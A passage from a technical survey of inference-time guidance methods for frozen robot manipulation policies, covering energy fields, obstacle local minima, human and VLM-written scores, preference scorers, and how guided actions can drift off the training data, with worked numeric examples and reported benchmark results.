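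A second term turns the gripper to face the target. Let r be the direction the gripper points and r* the unit vector from the gripper to the target. The energy is |r − r*|²/(2σ_R²), which equals (1 − cos θ)/σ_R², where θ is the angle between them. Song and colleagues give this term 2% of the weight of the positional pull. It does not control rotation about the gripper's own axis, so the policy still determines whether the fingers close across a handle or along it. It also favors a straight-line approach from the gripper's current position, which may be wrong for an object that the robot should pick up from above.

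### Following a demonstrated path

A single target cannot describe how to open a cabinet, because the hand has to reach the handle and then follow an arc. For such tasks, OmniGuide can use one video of a person doing them. A hand-tracking model called HaPTIC extracts the 3D position of the hand in each frame, giving a reference path h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. Song and colleagues describe the tracked point as the wrist in one part of the paper and the thumb in another. A gripper that followed the wrist would stop short of the handle, because the wrist is roughly 10 cm behind the fingertips.

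The reference path can also come from a motion planner. In simulation, Song and colleagues used cuRobo, which plans collision-free paths on a graphics processor, to connect positions above the object and its destination. They warn that these paths may run very close to obstacles, leaving the robot little clearance even if it follows them accurately.

The robot's chunk and the reference path usually differ in length and speed, so the program has to decide which points correspond. It goes through the robot's predicted positions in order and matches each to the nearest reference point, but it never returns to a reference point earlier than the last match. Suppose the reference path runs along a line through 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm:

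| Predicted position | Nearest point on the whole path | Match under the rule | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 2 cm backward |
| 16 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm | 4 cm forward |
| 12 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm | 8 cm forward |
| 27 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm | 3 cm forward |

The predicted movement slips back from 16 to 12 cm. Because the second position has already been matched to the reference point at 20 cm, the rule pulls the third forward, whereas simple nearest-point matching would pull it back to 10 cm and encourage the slip. Each match adds a quadratic energy like the one for a target, so with σ = 0.1 m the four pulls have strengths of 2, 4, 8 and 3. If a position matches the last reference point, matching stops and later positions in the chunk are not pulled.

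The matching starts again from the beginning of the path each time it runs. This lets the robot try again after missing a handle, because the program matches the path to the gripper's current position. But the match is ambiguous when a path doubles back. To open a drawer, the gripper may move forward through 10 and 20 cm to a handle at 30 cm, then pull back through 20 and 10 cm. A gripper at 20 cm could be reaching or pulling, and the rule can match it to the pulling part before it has grasped the handle. The reference contains only positions, so the policy must decide when to close the gripper.

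### Where the pushes and pulls cancel

To combine fields, the program adds their weighted energies. Since each energy is the negative logarithm of a probability, adding them with equal weights is the same as multiplying the probabilities, as if the requirements were independent. A position scores well only if it meets every requirement reasonably well. Song and colleagues tested different weights and found that too much of one kind of guidance could undermine another, or even its own goal, and that the fields worked well together only within certain ranges of weights.

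Addition also brings back local minima. Consider a gripper moving along a line, with an obstacle at 0.45 m, a target behind it at 0.60 m, σ = 0.1 m and equal weights. The gripper stalls where the pull equals the push:

(0.60 − x)/0.01 = 1/(0.45 − x)

At x = 0.40 m, the pull toward the target and the push away from the obstacle are both 20. At 0.35 m, the pull is 25 and the push only 10, so the gripper moves forward. At 0.42 m, the pull is 18 and the push about 33, so it moves back. The gripper therefore settles at 0.40 m, 5 cm in front of the obstacle and 20 cm short of the target.

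Changing the weights moves the stall without removing it. For simulated pick-and-place tasks, the appendix to OmniGuide lists weights of 5.0 for the pull and 0.05 for the push. With those weights, the gripper in this example would stall 0.7 mm from the surface, close enough that a small error in the map would cause contact. Clipping can remove the stall but cause a collision. With equal weights and the push capped at 10, the pull is stronger all the way to the surface, where it is still 15, so the guided plan runs straight into the obstacle.

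Whether this traps the gripper in 3D depends on the obstacle's shape. A flat panel pushes the gripper only backward, while the target's pull keeps it on the line to the target, so it stays stuck. If the obstacle is a ball with a radius of 5 cm and the gripper is 1 mm off that line, the ball pushes it outward with a strength of 0.2 and the target pulls it inward with only 0.1, so it drifts sideways and slips past.

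Koren and Borenstein's doorway problem is milder in OmniGuide because it counts repulsion only from the nearest surface, not from every part of the door frame. As a probe point approaches the middle of a 16 cm gap, the backward push peaks at a strength of about 6, while a target 20 cm away would pull the point through with a strength of 20.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their fields can have local minima, but argue that the policy's own motion can carry the robot out. The guidance is zero at such a point, so the policy's velocity alone determines the next step. Policies trained on human demonstrations tend to keep moving, because the people in the recordings rarely stood still. In the researchers' test in a cluttered scene built to create a minimum, the policy's movements were enough to get the robot out, and guidance still improved both success and safety.

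This is plausible, but a demonstration in one scene cannot show how often it works. The robot also has to move the right way. If it moves 5 cm sideways from where it stalled in front of the flat panel, the target pulls it back with a strength of 5, before multiplying by λ. A policy that has learned to reach around panels can overcome that pull, but one that heads straight for the target will be repelled by the panel again.

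Gökmen and colleagues provide better evidence that a policy contributes something simple attraction lacks. They tested a controller that moved the gripper straight to the target and returned control to π0.5 within 8 cm of it. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, the controller lowered success from 26.4% to 17.9%. They attribute the loss to discarding what the policy had learned about approaching objects and avoiding obstacles. On the 62 difficult tasks, where the policy usually headed for the wrong place, the controller raised success from 5.3% to 16.7%. The policy's own motion is therefore most useful when its general direction is already right.

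### Affordance Field Intervention

Policies sometimes get stuck on their own, which weakens the argument that a policy's habit of moving will free it from a minimum. *Affordance Field Intervention* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) describes a "memory trap", in which a VLA repeats a movement from its training data after someone has moved the object. The gripper goes to the old location and may stop there. The paper's method uses a spatial field to detect the problem and find a way out.

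GPT-4o divides the instruction into stages and names the current target. A segmentation model finds the target in the image, and a depth camera gives its 3D position. The program then assigns each cell of a 3D grid a cost, which is the sum of a term that grows with distance from the target and one that is high near obstacles. To allow grasping, it ignores obstacles immediately around the gripper and the target. This avoids OmniGuide's dependence on CLIP scores but leaves a glass right beside the target unprotected.

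The field does not change the denoising. The program waits until the gripper has barely moved for a while and is still far from the target, then does the following:

1. It moves the gripper back to the recent position with the lowest cost.
2. It picks several low-cost waypoints nearby.
3. The robot visits each waypoint, and the policy generates several action chunks from there.
4. The program adds up the cost along each chunk and carries out the cheapest one.

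The best-performing setting uses 10 waypoints with 8 chunks at each, so the program chooses among 80 candidates. The method needs no gradients, so it works with a policy that returns only finished actions. But the robot has to physically move to the waypoints, which takes time.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with four tasks, after fine-tuning π0 on 68 to 80 demonstrations per task. Each task had 20 trials in the familiar setting and 20 with each of four changes, which affected object positions, colors, the objects or task details, and the background. Average success rose from 61% to 87% for putting a carrot in a pot, 63% to 80% for removing a lid, 60% to 82% for inserting a pen, and 64% to 86% for stacking rolls of tape. With changed positions, successes across the four tasks rose from 34 to 56 out of 80 trials.

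A further test shows how the benefit depends on the distance that the object has moved:

| Shift of the object | π0 alone | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10 cm along x | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 15 cm along x | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 10 cm along y | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 15 cm along y | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 10 cm along both | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

At 15 cm the field still marks the object's new position, but the policy rarely produces a chunk that completes the task there.

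Moving back before searching seems to matter. Without it, successes with shifted objects fell from 13 to 8 in 20 trials, close to the 6 achieved by the policy alone, although so few trials leave considerable doubt. The trap detector made less difference, since always intervening at step 30 instead gave 12 successes.

Xu and colleagues ran simulated tests on LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark that changes familiar tasks. On tasks with the objects moved, π0.5 improved from 54.0% to 75.7% in one group and from 56.4% to 73.2% in another. These averages match the results for individual tasks, but the paper's text reports increases from 52.4% to 78.2% and from 67.3% to 82.5%.

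Gökmen and colleagues obtained much weaker results with a simplified version of the method. On their 62 difficult tasks, it raised π0.5's success rate from 5.3% to 8.1%. On LIBERO-Pro with changed object positions, the closest match to the original test, the success rate rose only from 26.6% to 27.1%. Averaged over four kinds of change, the rate fell from 58.9% to 55.0%. On RoboLab-120, it fell from 26.4% to 23.9%.

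The simplified version had exact object positions from the simulator, so poor perception does not explain the difference. But it allowed only two recoveries in each phase of a task, and the researchers were comparing it with their own method. The lower starting success rate suggests that their position changes were also harder. Another of their experiments points to a more basic limit. In one scene, they asked π0.5 for a particular pack of butter from 32 different random starts, and it picked up another object every time. Ranking those chunks with a field cannot yield a correct one, unless moving the gripper to a new waypoint first leads the policy to generate something different.

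## How are instructions and human preferences turned into guidance?

A field built from the positions of obstacles and targets can keep a gripper off a shelf and pull it toward a cup, but it can't express instructions or preferences such as "turn the key before you pull the door" or "take the red mug, even if the gray one is closer". Steering a policy with these requires a score that changes smoothly with the action chunk, so that its gradient can be added during denoising. A person can define the score by pointing at something, a VLM can write it as a short program, or a network can learn it from pictures, corrections or earlier attempts.

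### Pointing, sketching and pushing

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025, let a person intervene while the robot is working. They trained nothing for the guidance and tested three kinds of input:

- **A point.** The person clicks on a pixel in the camera image, and a depth camera supplies its 3D position. The energy is the average distance between that position and every position on the planned path.
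- **A sketch.** The person draws a path. The program stretches or shortens it to the length of the plan and adds up the distances between matching positions.
- **A push.** The person moves the arm by hand. The program overwrites the start of the plan with that movement, and the policy continues from wherever the arm ends up.

Adding the energy's gradient at each denoising step often produced poor motion. Wang and colleagues argue that this behaves like sampling from a sum of two distributions, which gives some probability to any plan that is likely under the policy or matches the person's input. They wanted the product, which favors only plans that do both. If someone clicks on an empty spot between two bowls, a sum allows plans that reach for that spot, while a product leads to the nearer bowl.

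OmniGuide's derivation also aims for a product, but that requires the correct gradient at every noise level. Wang and colleagues compute their gradient on the noisy plan itself, which only roughly approximates the correct one. To compensate, they use stochastic sampling, which stays at each noise level for several rounds. In each round, the program takes a guided step to a clean estimate, then adds noise to return to the same level. This gives the policy several chances to pull the plan back toward learned movements before the noise level drops.

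They tried this on a real arm in a toy kitchen, with a small diffusion policy trained on 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a microwave and 60 of putting it in a sink. A person watched the robot begin one action and tried to switch it to another. Motion counted as valid if the action succeeded and made sense in sequence, so the robot had to open the microwave before putting the bowl in.

| Steering | Followed the person | Valid motion | Both |
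|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Point, ordinary guidance | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Point, stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm was the most reliable way to change what the robot tried to do, but the attempt usually failed because the push left the arm somewhere the demonstrations had not covered. Stochastic sampling gave the best balance between redirecting the robot and completing the task, though it required running the network several times per noise level. Ordinary guidance did no better than no steering, partly because Wang and colleagues had to keep it weak to avoid incoherent motion.

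The timing of guidance also matters. In a simulated block-stacking task, people sketched a path to the block they wanted. With guidance throughout denoising, the robot chose that block in 86% of trials but successfully picked up or placed a block in only 15%. When guidance stopped before the later steps, the figures were 83% and 84%. Guidance in the early steps determined which block the robot would go for, while guidance in the later steps mainly forced the arm to copy the curves of the sketch. A constant guidance strength tends to act late, so it is poorly suited to choosing between objects.

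*RoboPrompt* (2026) uses a separate module to turn sparse human input into a rough draft of the movement. The policy then refines the draft, starting from a chosen point in the denoising process. Starting closer to pure noise gives the policy more control and the person less.

### A score written by a VLM

VLS requires only an instruction from the person. Liu and colleagues train no new network for it, relying on several pretrained ones. The program first reduces the scene to a few 3D keypoints:

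1. A VLM names the objects and regions that matter for the task.
2. SAM, a model that outlines objects in images, marks their pixels.
3. DINOv2, a vision network, describes each patch of the image with a list of numbers that captures its appearance.
4. A depth image gives each marked pixel a 3D position. The program attaches the appearance numbers to the coordinates and groups similar points into clusters, which supply the keypoints.

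Clustering on both appearance and position can separate a mug's handle from its body even though they touch. The VLM then splits the task into stages and writes a scoring function for each in PyTorch, a programming library that computes gradients automatically. These functions run at every denoising step without calling the VLM again.

Suppose the instruction is "put the mug on the plate, but don't carry it over the laptop". The stages might be grasping, carrying and releasing. The following function for the carrying stage is an illustration, not code from VLS:

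```python
def carry_score(path, keypoints):
    # path: predicted gripper positions in meters
    goal = keypoints["plate"] + torch.tensor([0.0, 0.0, 0.10])
    reach = torch.exp(-torch.norm(path[-1] - goal) / 0.20)

    gap = torch.norm(path[:, :2] - keypoints["laptop"][:2], dim=1)
    clear = torch.sigmoid((gap.min() - 0.25) / 0.03)
    return reach * clear
```

The first part rises toward 1 as the end of the path approaches a point 10 cm above the plate. The second falls toward 0 if any part of the path comes within about 25 cm of the laptop's center, measured horizontally. A path that ends 20 cm from the goal and passes 30 cm from the laptop scores 0.37 × 0.84 = 0.31. If it passes 20 cm from the laptop instead, it scores 0.06. A rule that returned zero inside 25 cm would be easier to read, but it would have no gradient there to move the path away from the laptop.

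A higher score R is better, so the program adds the score's gradient, scaled by λ, to the velocity v, giving v + λ∇R. It denoises a batch of action chunks at once.

**Spreading the samples.** Early in denoising, chunks in the batch repel one another so that they don't all converge on the same route. The repulsion comes from the gradient of the inverse distance between two chunks, so it is 16 times as strong at a distance of 0.5 as at 2. The printed formula has the wrong sign and would pull the chunks together if used in the same guidance equation as the score, so the program presumably subtracts it.

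**Resampling by score.** As denoising proceeds, the program redraws the batch, choosing each chunk with probability proportional to exp(R), so high-scoring chunks tend to be duplicated and low-scoring ones dropped. This can move the batch to a different route, which a gradient alone often can't do. But the effect depends on the scale of the scoring function the VLM generated. With the two scores above, the better path is only 1.3 times as likely to be chosen as the worse one. If the scores were multiplied by 10, the ratio would be about 12.

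The guidance strength also changes as the robot works:

λ = λ_max · sigmoid(1 − R_now/R_first)

R_first is the score of the first chunk in the current stage, and R_now is the score of the latest chunk. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. λ is 50% of its maximum if the score hasn't changed, 27% if it has doubled, and 62% if it has halved. Guidance is therefore strong while the robot is off course and weaker near the end of a stage, when the policy has to handle fine movements.

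This works only for positive scores. A VLM could easily write the score as the negative distance to the target. If the distance then shrank from 40 cm to 10 cm, the ratio would be 0.25 and λ would rise to 68% of its maximum, so the guidance would get stronger just as the policy needed more control over the robot.

Two score thresholds determine when the stage ends. The program advances when the score is above the upper threshold, reinforces the current stage when the score is below the lower one, and otherwise continues as before. The gap between the thresholds keeps small changes in the score from switching the program back and forth, as they could with a single cutoff. When a score triggers a switch, the program prompts the VLM to interpret what happened and choose either the next scoring function or the current one.

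A score written by a model can also steer a policy without gradients. In *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025), which *VLS* cites as the most closely related work, a foundation model infers the goal and writes an objective, and an evolutionary procedure repeatedly improves a set of proposed actions against it. *Cue the Flow* (Wang, Galimi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trained adapter instead of a score. A vision model marks the object that the instruction refers to, and the adapter rescales and shifts the frozen policy's velocity accordingly. This raised average success on tabletop deliveries from 38.9% to 72.2%. When both the objects and the instructions were unfamiliar, success rose from zero to 66.7%.

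### Pictures of the outcome

Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, NeurIPS 2025) steers a policy with pictures of results a person wants or doesn't want, such as an open drawer or a cup on a saucer.

This requires a way to predict what a chunk will lead to. Du and Song train a dynamics model, a network that takes the current image and a chunk of actions and predicts how the scene will look much later, or at the end of the attempt. It predicts the DINOv2 description of the future image instead of the pixels. The score compares that prediction z with the descriptions of the wanted pictures, z⁺, and the unwanted ones, z⁻:

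d = log Σ exp(−|z − z⁺|²/σ) − log Σ exp(−|z − z⁻|²/σ)

Each sum runs over the pictures of one kind, and σ sets how sharply the score distinguishes near matches from distant ones. When one wanted picture is much closer than the rest, it supplies nearly all the pull. When several are about equally close, their pulls are averaged, which helps if each picture is a poor match in a different way.

With one wanted and one unwanted picture, the subtraction cancels the squared terms and leaves a constant push from the unwanted description toward the wanted one. The push doesn't fade when the prediction matches the wanted picture, so the policy has to keep the movement sensible.

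The dynamics model must also handle half-denoised action chunks, so Du and Song add noise to the actions when they train it. They then use the gradient of d with the repeated rounds that Wang and colleagues introduced. They tested DynaGuide in simulation on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm moves blocks and operates drawers, switches and doors on a desk. With DynaGuide, the robot performed the chosen action on the fixed parts of the desk in 70% of trials on average, 8.7 times as often as with the unguided policy.

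A policy that Du and Song trained to take a goal picture as input did even better on that test, with nearly perfect results. But when the pictures showed the desired drawer position with the robot and everything else in random places, its success rate fell below 10%, and DynaGuide's was 5.4 times as high on average. This is probably the more realistic test, because anyone who can photograph a scene can make such pictures.

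DynaGuide could also bring out rare behavior. When the training data included only 1% of the original demonstrations of turning on a switch, guidance still produced that action 40% of the time. On a real arm running a publicly available policy for putting cups on saucers, DynaGuide selected the requested cup color in 72.5% of trials and found a red cup behind a gray one in 80%. It also doubled how often the robot touched a computer mouse, which the policy had never learned to handle, though the robot still touched the cups more often.

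A picture of the result doesn't show how to reach it. Someone who wants the robot to open a drawer slowly, or by its left handle, can't specify that with a photograph of an open drawer. Du and Song list this as a limitation.

### Corrections as preferences

A person who takes over to correct a robot's mistake shows which action they prefer. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns these interventions into training data for a scorer. The method first fine-tunes π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of a task, then freezes the model. An operator watches the robot attempt the task 50 times and takes over when needed, for a total of 2 to 5 seconds per attempt.

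For every 10-action stretch of human control, the program has the frozen policy generate a chunk from the same starting situation. The human's 10 actions and the first 10 of the robot's form a pair, with the human's marked as better. The scorer F then learns to predict these choices:

p(human preferred) = sigmoid((F(human) − F(robot))/T)

The temperature T sets how large a score difference counts as decisive. With T = 1, a human score one point higher gives a predicted preference of 73%. The scorer can be small because it uses scene features that π0.5 already computes. During denoising, the program takes the gradient of F at the clean estimate and adds it to the velocity, without differentiating through the policy's network.

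A scorer that ranks pairs correctly can still be unsafe to use this way, because training keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two scores, and a wide gap over a small change in action means a steep gradient. Tang and colleagues therefore add two penalties. One applies when the gradient on the intervention pairs exceeds a limit. The other pushes the gradient toward zero near actions from the original demonstrations, so that the scorer has little effect on the policy where it already behaves like an expert.

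They tested the result on four real insertion tasks, with Ethernet, USB and SATA connectors and a charger. Across 200 trials, success rose from 69% to 90.5%, far more than chance would explain. Fine-tuning the whole policy on the same corrections reached 84.5%. That 6-point gap is less than two standard errors, so it is safer to conclude that guidance, which didn't change the policy again, did about as well as fine-tuning. Even 10 intervention episodes per task raised success to 78.5%.

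The gradient may not be essential. When the program instead generated five complete chunks and executed the one the scorer ranked highest, success was 92%. Evidently, the policy was already producing good insertions some of the time, and the scorer could identify them.

### Kinds of motion, touch and a new body

Other learned guides supply information that the policy lacks or uses badly. *PriGo* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict from the images and instruction which of eight kinds of motion should come next, such as grasping, pulling or rotating. A formula estimates which kinds a proposed chunk contains, and the gradient reduces the mismatch between the chunk and the prediction. The labels are crude enough to be produced from existing recordings without extra work. For example, "push" means moving along the robot's forward axis, so reaching for a cup counts as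 pushing.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, Li and colleagues raised π0's average success from 85.6% to 88.2%, and the largest gain among four policies was 4.5 points. They report a 26-point gain on three long tasks with a real arm, but ran only 10 trials per task, and they call the gains limited.

Touch helps where cameras can't see what matters, such as how a key sits in the gripper. *TouchGuide* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a contact model for each task. The model learns to give high scores to actions recorded at the same moment as a touch reading and low scores to actions from other moments. The policy denoises from vision alone at first, and the contact model steers only the later steps. This reverses the schedule that worked for block stacking, which makes sense because the early steps choose what to do and the later ones settle the details of contact.

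Over five tasks, including lacing a shoe and passing a potato chip between two arms, π0.5's average score rose from 35.9% to 58.0%. Giving the policy the touch readings as an extra input lowered the average to 30.3%. A version that predicted future images and touch readings, in the style of DynaGuide, reached only 36.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that predicted outcomes are a poor guide in fine work because a tiny error changes the whole future. When the contact model was not trained on noisy actions, the average on three tasks fell from 62.5% to 39.2%.

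Han and Niranjani (2026), in *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance*, adapt a policy to a robot with different mechanics. They run frozen π0 on both the old and the new robot, collect the successful chunks, and train a classifier with 0.8 million weights to tell which robot each chunk came from. Its gradient pushes chunks toward those that succeed on the new robot. Unlike OmniGuide, the method keeps the factor (1 − τ)/τ from the exact derivation, but it limits each push to 20% of the size of the policy's velocity.

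With softer or slower controllers, average success in simulation rose from 72% to 80% over 2,400 trials. With weakened wrist motors, one arm improved from 70% to 85%, while another fell from 41% to 25%. Across all 12 robot variants in the main group of tasks, the average gain was 0.3 points.

### What "frozen" leaves to train

The methods differ in how much training the guide and the policy need beforehand:

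| Source | Trained for guidance | What the guide covers | Policy before freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing | Any point, sketch or push | Trained for each test environment |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing | Any instruction the VLM can turn into code | In LIBERO tests, π0.5 already fine-tuned on LIBERO |
| Du and Song | Dynamics model | Outcomes like those in its training data | Trained on CALVIN; public cup policy on the real arm |
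| Tang and colleagues | Preference scorer | One task | π0.5 fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task |
| Li and colleagues | Motion classifier | Many tasks in similar settings | Public or newly fine-tuned policies |
| Zhang and colleagues | Contact model | One task | 20 to 100 demonstrations per task |
| Han and Niranjani | Robot classifier | One robot and one family of tasks | Public π0 fine-tuned on LIBERO |

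If a robot will only ever do one task, training a scorer may be little easier than fine-tuning the policy. Guidance makes more sense when one guide can serve many requests, as a dynamics model can, or when the guide needs no training.

### When the guide misreads the person

Guidance can fail because it reflects the wrong preferences or because it is too strong. In PreferenceFlow, excessive strength did far more damage. When Tang and colleagues randomly reversed the preference labels, success was 63.5%, compared with 69% for the policy alone, a difference small enough to be chance. With correct labels and the same guidance strength, success was 5% without the penalty on gradients near demonstrated actions and 15% without the limit on steep gradients. Reducing the strength raised success to 74.5% and 81%, respectively.

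Random labels are a mild test, though, because their errors mostly cancel, leaving the scorer with no consistent direction. Consistent errors are more dangerous. When Han and Niranjani tried their classifier on an arm with a locked wrist, success fell from 68.5% to 36% because the guided plans included a rotation the wrist couldn't make. Their 20% limit didn't prevent this, since ten small pushes in the same wrong direction add up. When they switched the guidance on only after the first grasp, success returned to 67%.

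Even with good labels, a scorer may also learn to recognize a human style of movement instead of what makes an insertion work. Human operators move differently from a policy, so the scorer can rank the pairs correctly by style alone. To discourage this, Tang and colleagues score each action separately. Success fell from 90.5% to 77% when they let the scorer compare actions across time, and they hypothesize that this happened because the comparison makes style easier to detect.

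VLS has a different problem because the program measures progress with the same function that steers the robot. Suppose a person facing the robot asks for the mug to be put on "the left plate", and the VLM interprets "left" from the camera's point of view. The score rises as the mug nears the wrong plate, the guidance relaxes, and the program moves to the next stage. The VLM's check at the end of the stage might catch the mistake, but the same model could easily make it again. If the frozen policy interpreted the instruction correctly, its actions might work against the guidance, and the outcome would then depend on λ.

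An operator can at least inspect that kind of mistake, because a scoring function is a few lines of code and a program can draw the keypoints it uses on the camera image before the arm moves. A learned scorer can't be inspected this way, so finding out whether it will help usually takes trials on the robot. Han and Niranjani preregistered a rule for deciding when to use their guidance, and the rule failed.

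## Do guided actions remain ones the policy can carry out?

The PreferenceFlow tests showed that guidance can raise an action's score and still spoil the movement. The robot's ability to grasp, insert or turn objects comes entirely from the policy, so guidance helps only if the policy could plausibly have produced the guided action by itself.

### The distribution to aim for

Ideally, the sampler would draw finished action chunks A in proportion to

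p(A) · exp(−L(A))

where p(A) is the policy's own probability for the chunk and L(A) is its energy, or cost.

Exact guidance can make rare movements common, though it can't create movements that the policy never makes. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the policy makes its usual movement, with an energy of 5, 999 times and a rare movement, with zero energy, once. Guidance multiplies each movement's probability by e^(−energy), giving weights of 0.999 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067 and 0.001, so the rare movement now occurs 13% of the time. Doubling the usual movement's energy to 10 raises that to 96%. Even with perfect sampling, strong guidance relies on movements that seldom appeared in training.

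Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, derive the exact correction for a sampler that adds fresh noise as it runs, and apply it to a policy that generates actions one at a time while the robot moves. Without guidance, the sampler follows

dA = b dτ + √(2ε) dW

where b is the policy's drift, dW is random noise and ε sets how much of it there is. To reach the target distribution, the sampler replaces b with

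b + 2ε∇ log u(A, τ)

Here u is the average of exp(−future cost) over all the ways the unguided sampler could continue from A. If u is the same at every nearby state, the push is zero.

This correction is the smallest change that reaches the target. If the cost depends only on the finished action, guidance has to change how often each finished action occurs, and this correction changes nothing else. Among runs that end in the same action, the intermediate steps keep their original distribution. Any other push that reached the target would alter those steps too, and so depart further from the policy. Relative entropy measures this departure. For a push Δb, it is the average of |Δb|²/(4ε) summed over the run, so the same push is a larger departure when the sampler adds less noise (smaller ε).

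A standard flow-matching policy adds no noise after the start, so ε is zero and this formula gives no push. It needs the exact guided velocity derived earlier, in which the factor (1 − τ)/τ multiplies the gradient of the log of a similar average.

### When the average action is one nobody would take

Song and colleagues avoid computing that average by evaluating the energy once, at the clean estimate. For an ideal network, this estimate is the mean of the finished chunks that are still possible. They therefore replace the average of exp(−L) with exp(−L) evaluated at the average action, and the two can be very different.

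Suppose the policy is equally likely to pass a round obstacle 0.2 m to the left or right of its center. The obstacle has a radius of 0.1 m, so both routes clear it by 0.1 m. The energy falls steadily from 5 at the obstacle's center to 0 at its surface.

- **Exact average.** Both routes have zero energy, so the average of exp(−L) is 1 throughout denoising. No push is needed, and the exact correction gives none.
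- **Clean estimate.** Early in denoising, left and right are about equally likely, so the mean lies at the obstacle's center. There exp(−5) is about 0.007, as if a safe pass were almost impossible. Once the estimate is 2 cm left of center, the field pushes left with a strength of 50, before multiplying by λ.

The clean estimate stays inside the obstacle until one side is 75% likely. In this symmetrical case, the unnecessary push mostly moves each chunk sooner toward the side it was already approaching. But if the policy goes left 70% of the time, the estimate starts 8 cm left of center, and the field pushes nearly every chunk left. The guided robot then goes left more than 70% of the time, although both routes were safe and the target distribution is unchanged.

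The approximation can also omit a needed push. If the obstacle is moved onto the left route, centered at −0.2 m, the right route is free. The early clean estimate, at 0, is 10 cm clear of the obstacle's surface, so its energy is zero. The field doesn't push until the left route is 75% likely, whereas the exact correction favors the right route from the start. A field with a longer range would react sooner, but it would also push on routes that pass at a safe distance.

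This error shrinks late in denoising, but Feng and colleagues' bound on it also contains a factor of exp(L) evaluated at the clean estimate. With an energy of 5, that factor is about 148, so the bound is loosest when the average action lies inside an obstacle. OmniGuide's constant λ gives some protection by weakening the early guidance, but it also leads to more guidance late in denoising, which carries a different risk.

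Another solution is to sample the possible outcomes instead of averaging them. Jiang and colleagues simulate several continuations from the current action, average exp(−cost) over them, and differentiate the logarithm of that average. They use 64 three-step continuations for a simulated pushing task and 32 four-step ones for simulated arm tasks. In the obstacle example, every complete continuation would pass on one side or the other, so the average would be 1 and the unnecessary push would disappear.

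Sampling can require an impractical number of samples. In simulated locomotion, Feng and colleagues' sampling method scored 3.5 points higher on average than the best gradient method. On image restoration, it reached only about 9 decibels on a standard measure of fidelity to the original, while the other methods reached 23 to 28. Feng and colleagues attribute this failure to the complexity of the energy, which would take an infeasible number of samples to average accurately. A chunk of 15 actions for a seven-joint arm has 105 numbers, far fewer than an image, but cluttered scenes can also produce complicated energies.

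### How a push leaves the training data

Errors in the average affect which action the guidance favors. Strong guidance can also push the action chunk into regions where the policy's network was never trained.

During training, the network receives only blends of a demonstrated action and random noise. The starting noise has a standard deviation of 1, and at denoising time τ the noise in a blend has a standard deviation of 1 − τ. Suppose guidance moves one number in the chunk by 0.3. At τ = 0.1 that is a third of a standard deviation, and the result still looks like an ordinary noisy chunk, but at τ = 0.9 it is three standard deviations, which gives the network an input unlike almost anything in its training.

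Later steps only partly pull the chunk back. An ideal network would always aim at the average of the demonstrated actions that fit the noisy chunk. *Manifold-Stable Flow Matching* (Nazerian, Zhao and Pezeshki, 2026) explains that a real network isn't guaranteed to do this. Training makes the velocity error small on average over the sampled blends of noise and demonstrated actions, but a sample that has drifted away from the data may receive a velocity that takes it further away. Even an ideal network can't correct the last guidance push, because no step follows it.

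Nazerian and colleagues design the velocity field to pull actions toward the data. This raised the success rate from 74% to 82% on a simulated pushing task and from 60% to 72% on a simulated assembly task. Their method requires training a new policy, so it can't fix a frozen one.

Learned scorers add another danger, because the data may not determine which way an action should change. *RetraQ* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies critics, which are networks that predict how well an action will turn out. If every action in the data has v = 0, the critics u + 0.75v and u − 0.75v give identical scores on the data, but the first favors increasing v and the second favors decreasing it. A distance field doesn't have this problem, since it gives the distance to a shelf from any position. But it contains no more information than a critic does about which movements the policy can perform.

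Liu and colleagues followed a critic's gradient without restriction in a 16-dimensional test problem where they knew the true score. The critic predicted a score of 1.50 for the resulting actions, but their true score was −16.8.

### Filtering the push and pulling the action back

RetraQ uses the frozen policy to restrict both the direction of a push and where it ends. It works on a finished action a, after denoising. The program treats a as if it were still slightly noisy, at τ = 0.9, and runs the network once to clean it:

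R(a) = 0.9a + 0.1 · v(0.9a)

It then takes three steps:

1. It computes the critic's gradient at a.
2. It multiplies the gradient by the derivative of R. This keeps the directions in which the policy's actions vary and shrinks the others.
3. It moves the action along the filtered gradient and applies R to the result, which pulls it back toward the training data.

Filtering isn't enough because the demonstrated actions may lie on a curve. For example, if a door handle is 40 cm from its hinge, a hand that moves 10 cm along the tangent of the handle's arc ends up 1.2 cm outside the arc. The hand then has to be pulled back, even though it moved in the right direction.

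OmniGuide already does some filtering, because its chain rule passes the energy's gradient through a similar derivative of the clean estimate. The steps that follow each push also work somewhat like RetraQ's pull, except after the last one. RetraQ's experiments suggest that the pull is the more important part. On LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark, Liu and colleagues used the improved actions to train the policy further, with these final success rates:

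| Update | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before this training | 63.3% | 69.0% | 55.3% |
| Unrestricted gradient | 59.3% | 67.9% | 56.6% |
| Filter only | 63.5% | 70.9% | 57.8% |
| Pull back only | 75.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% |
| Filter and pull back | 78.1% | 81.3% | 66.4% |

Adding the filter to the pull gained 2 to 4 points, which is within the variation between training runs. These results come from reinforcement learning, which changed the policy's weights, so they are only indirect evidence of what the update does for a frozen policy.

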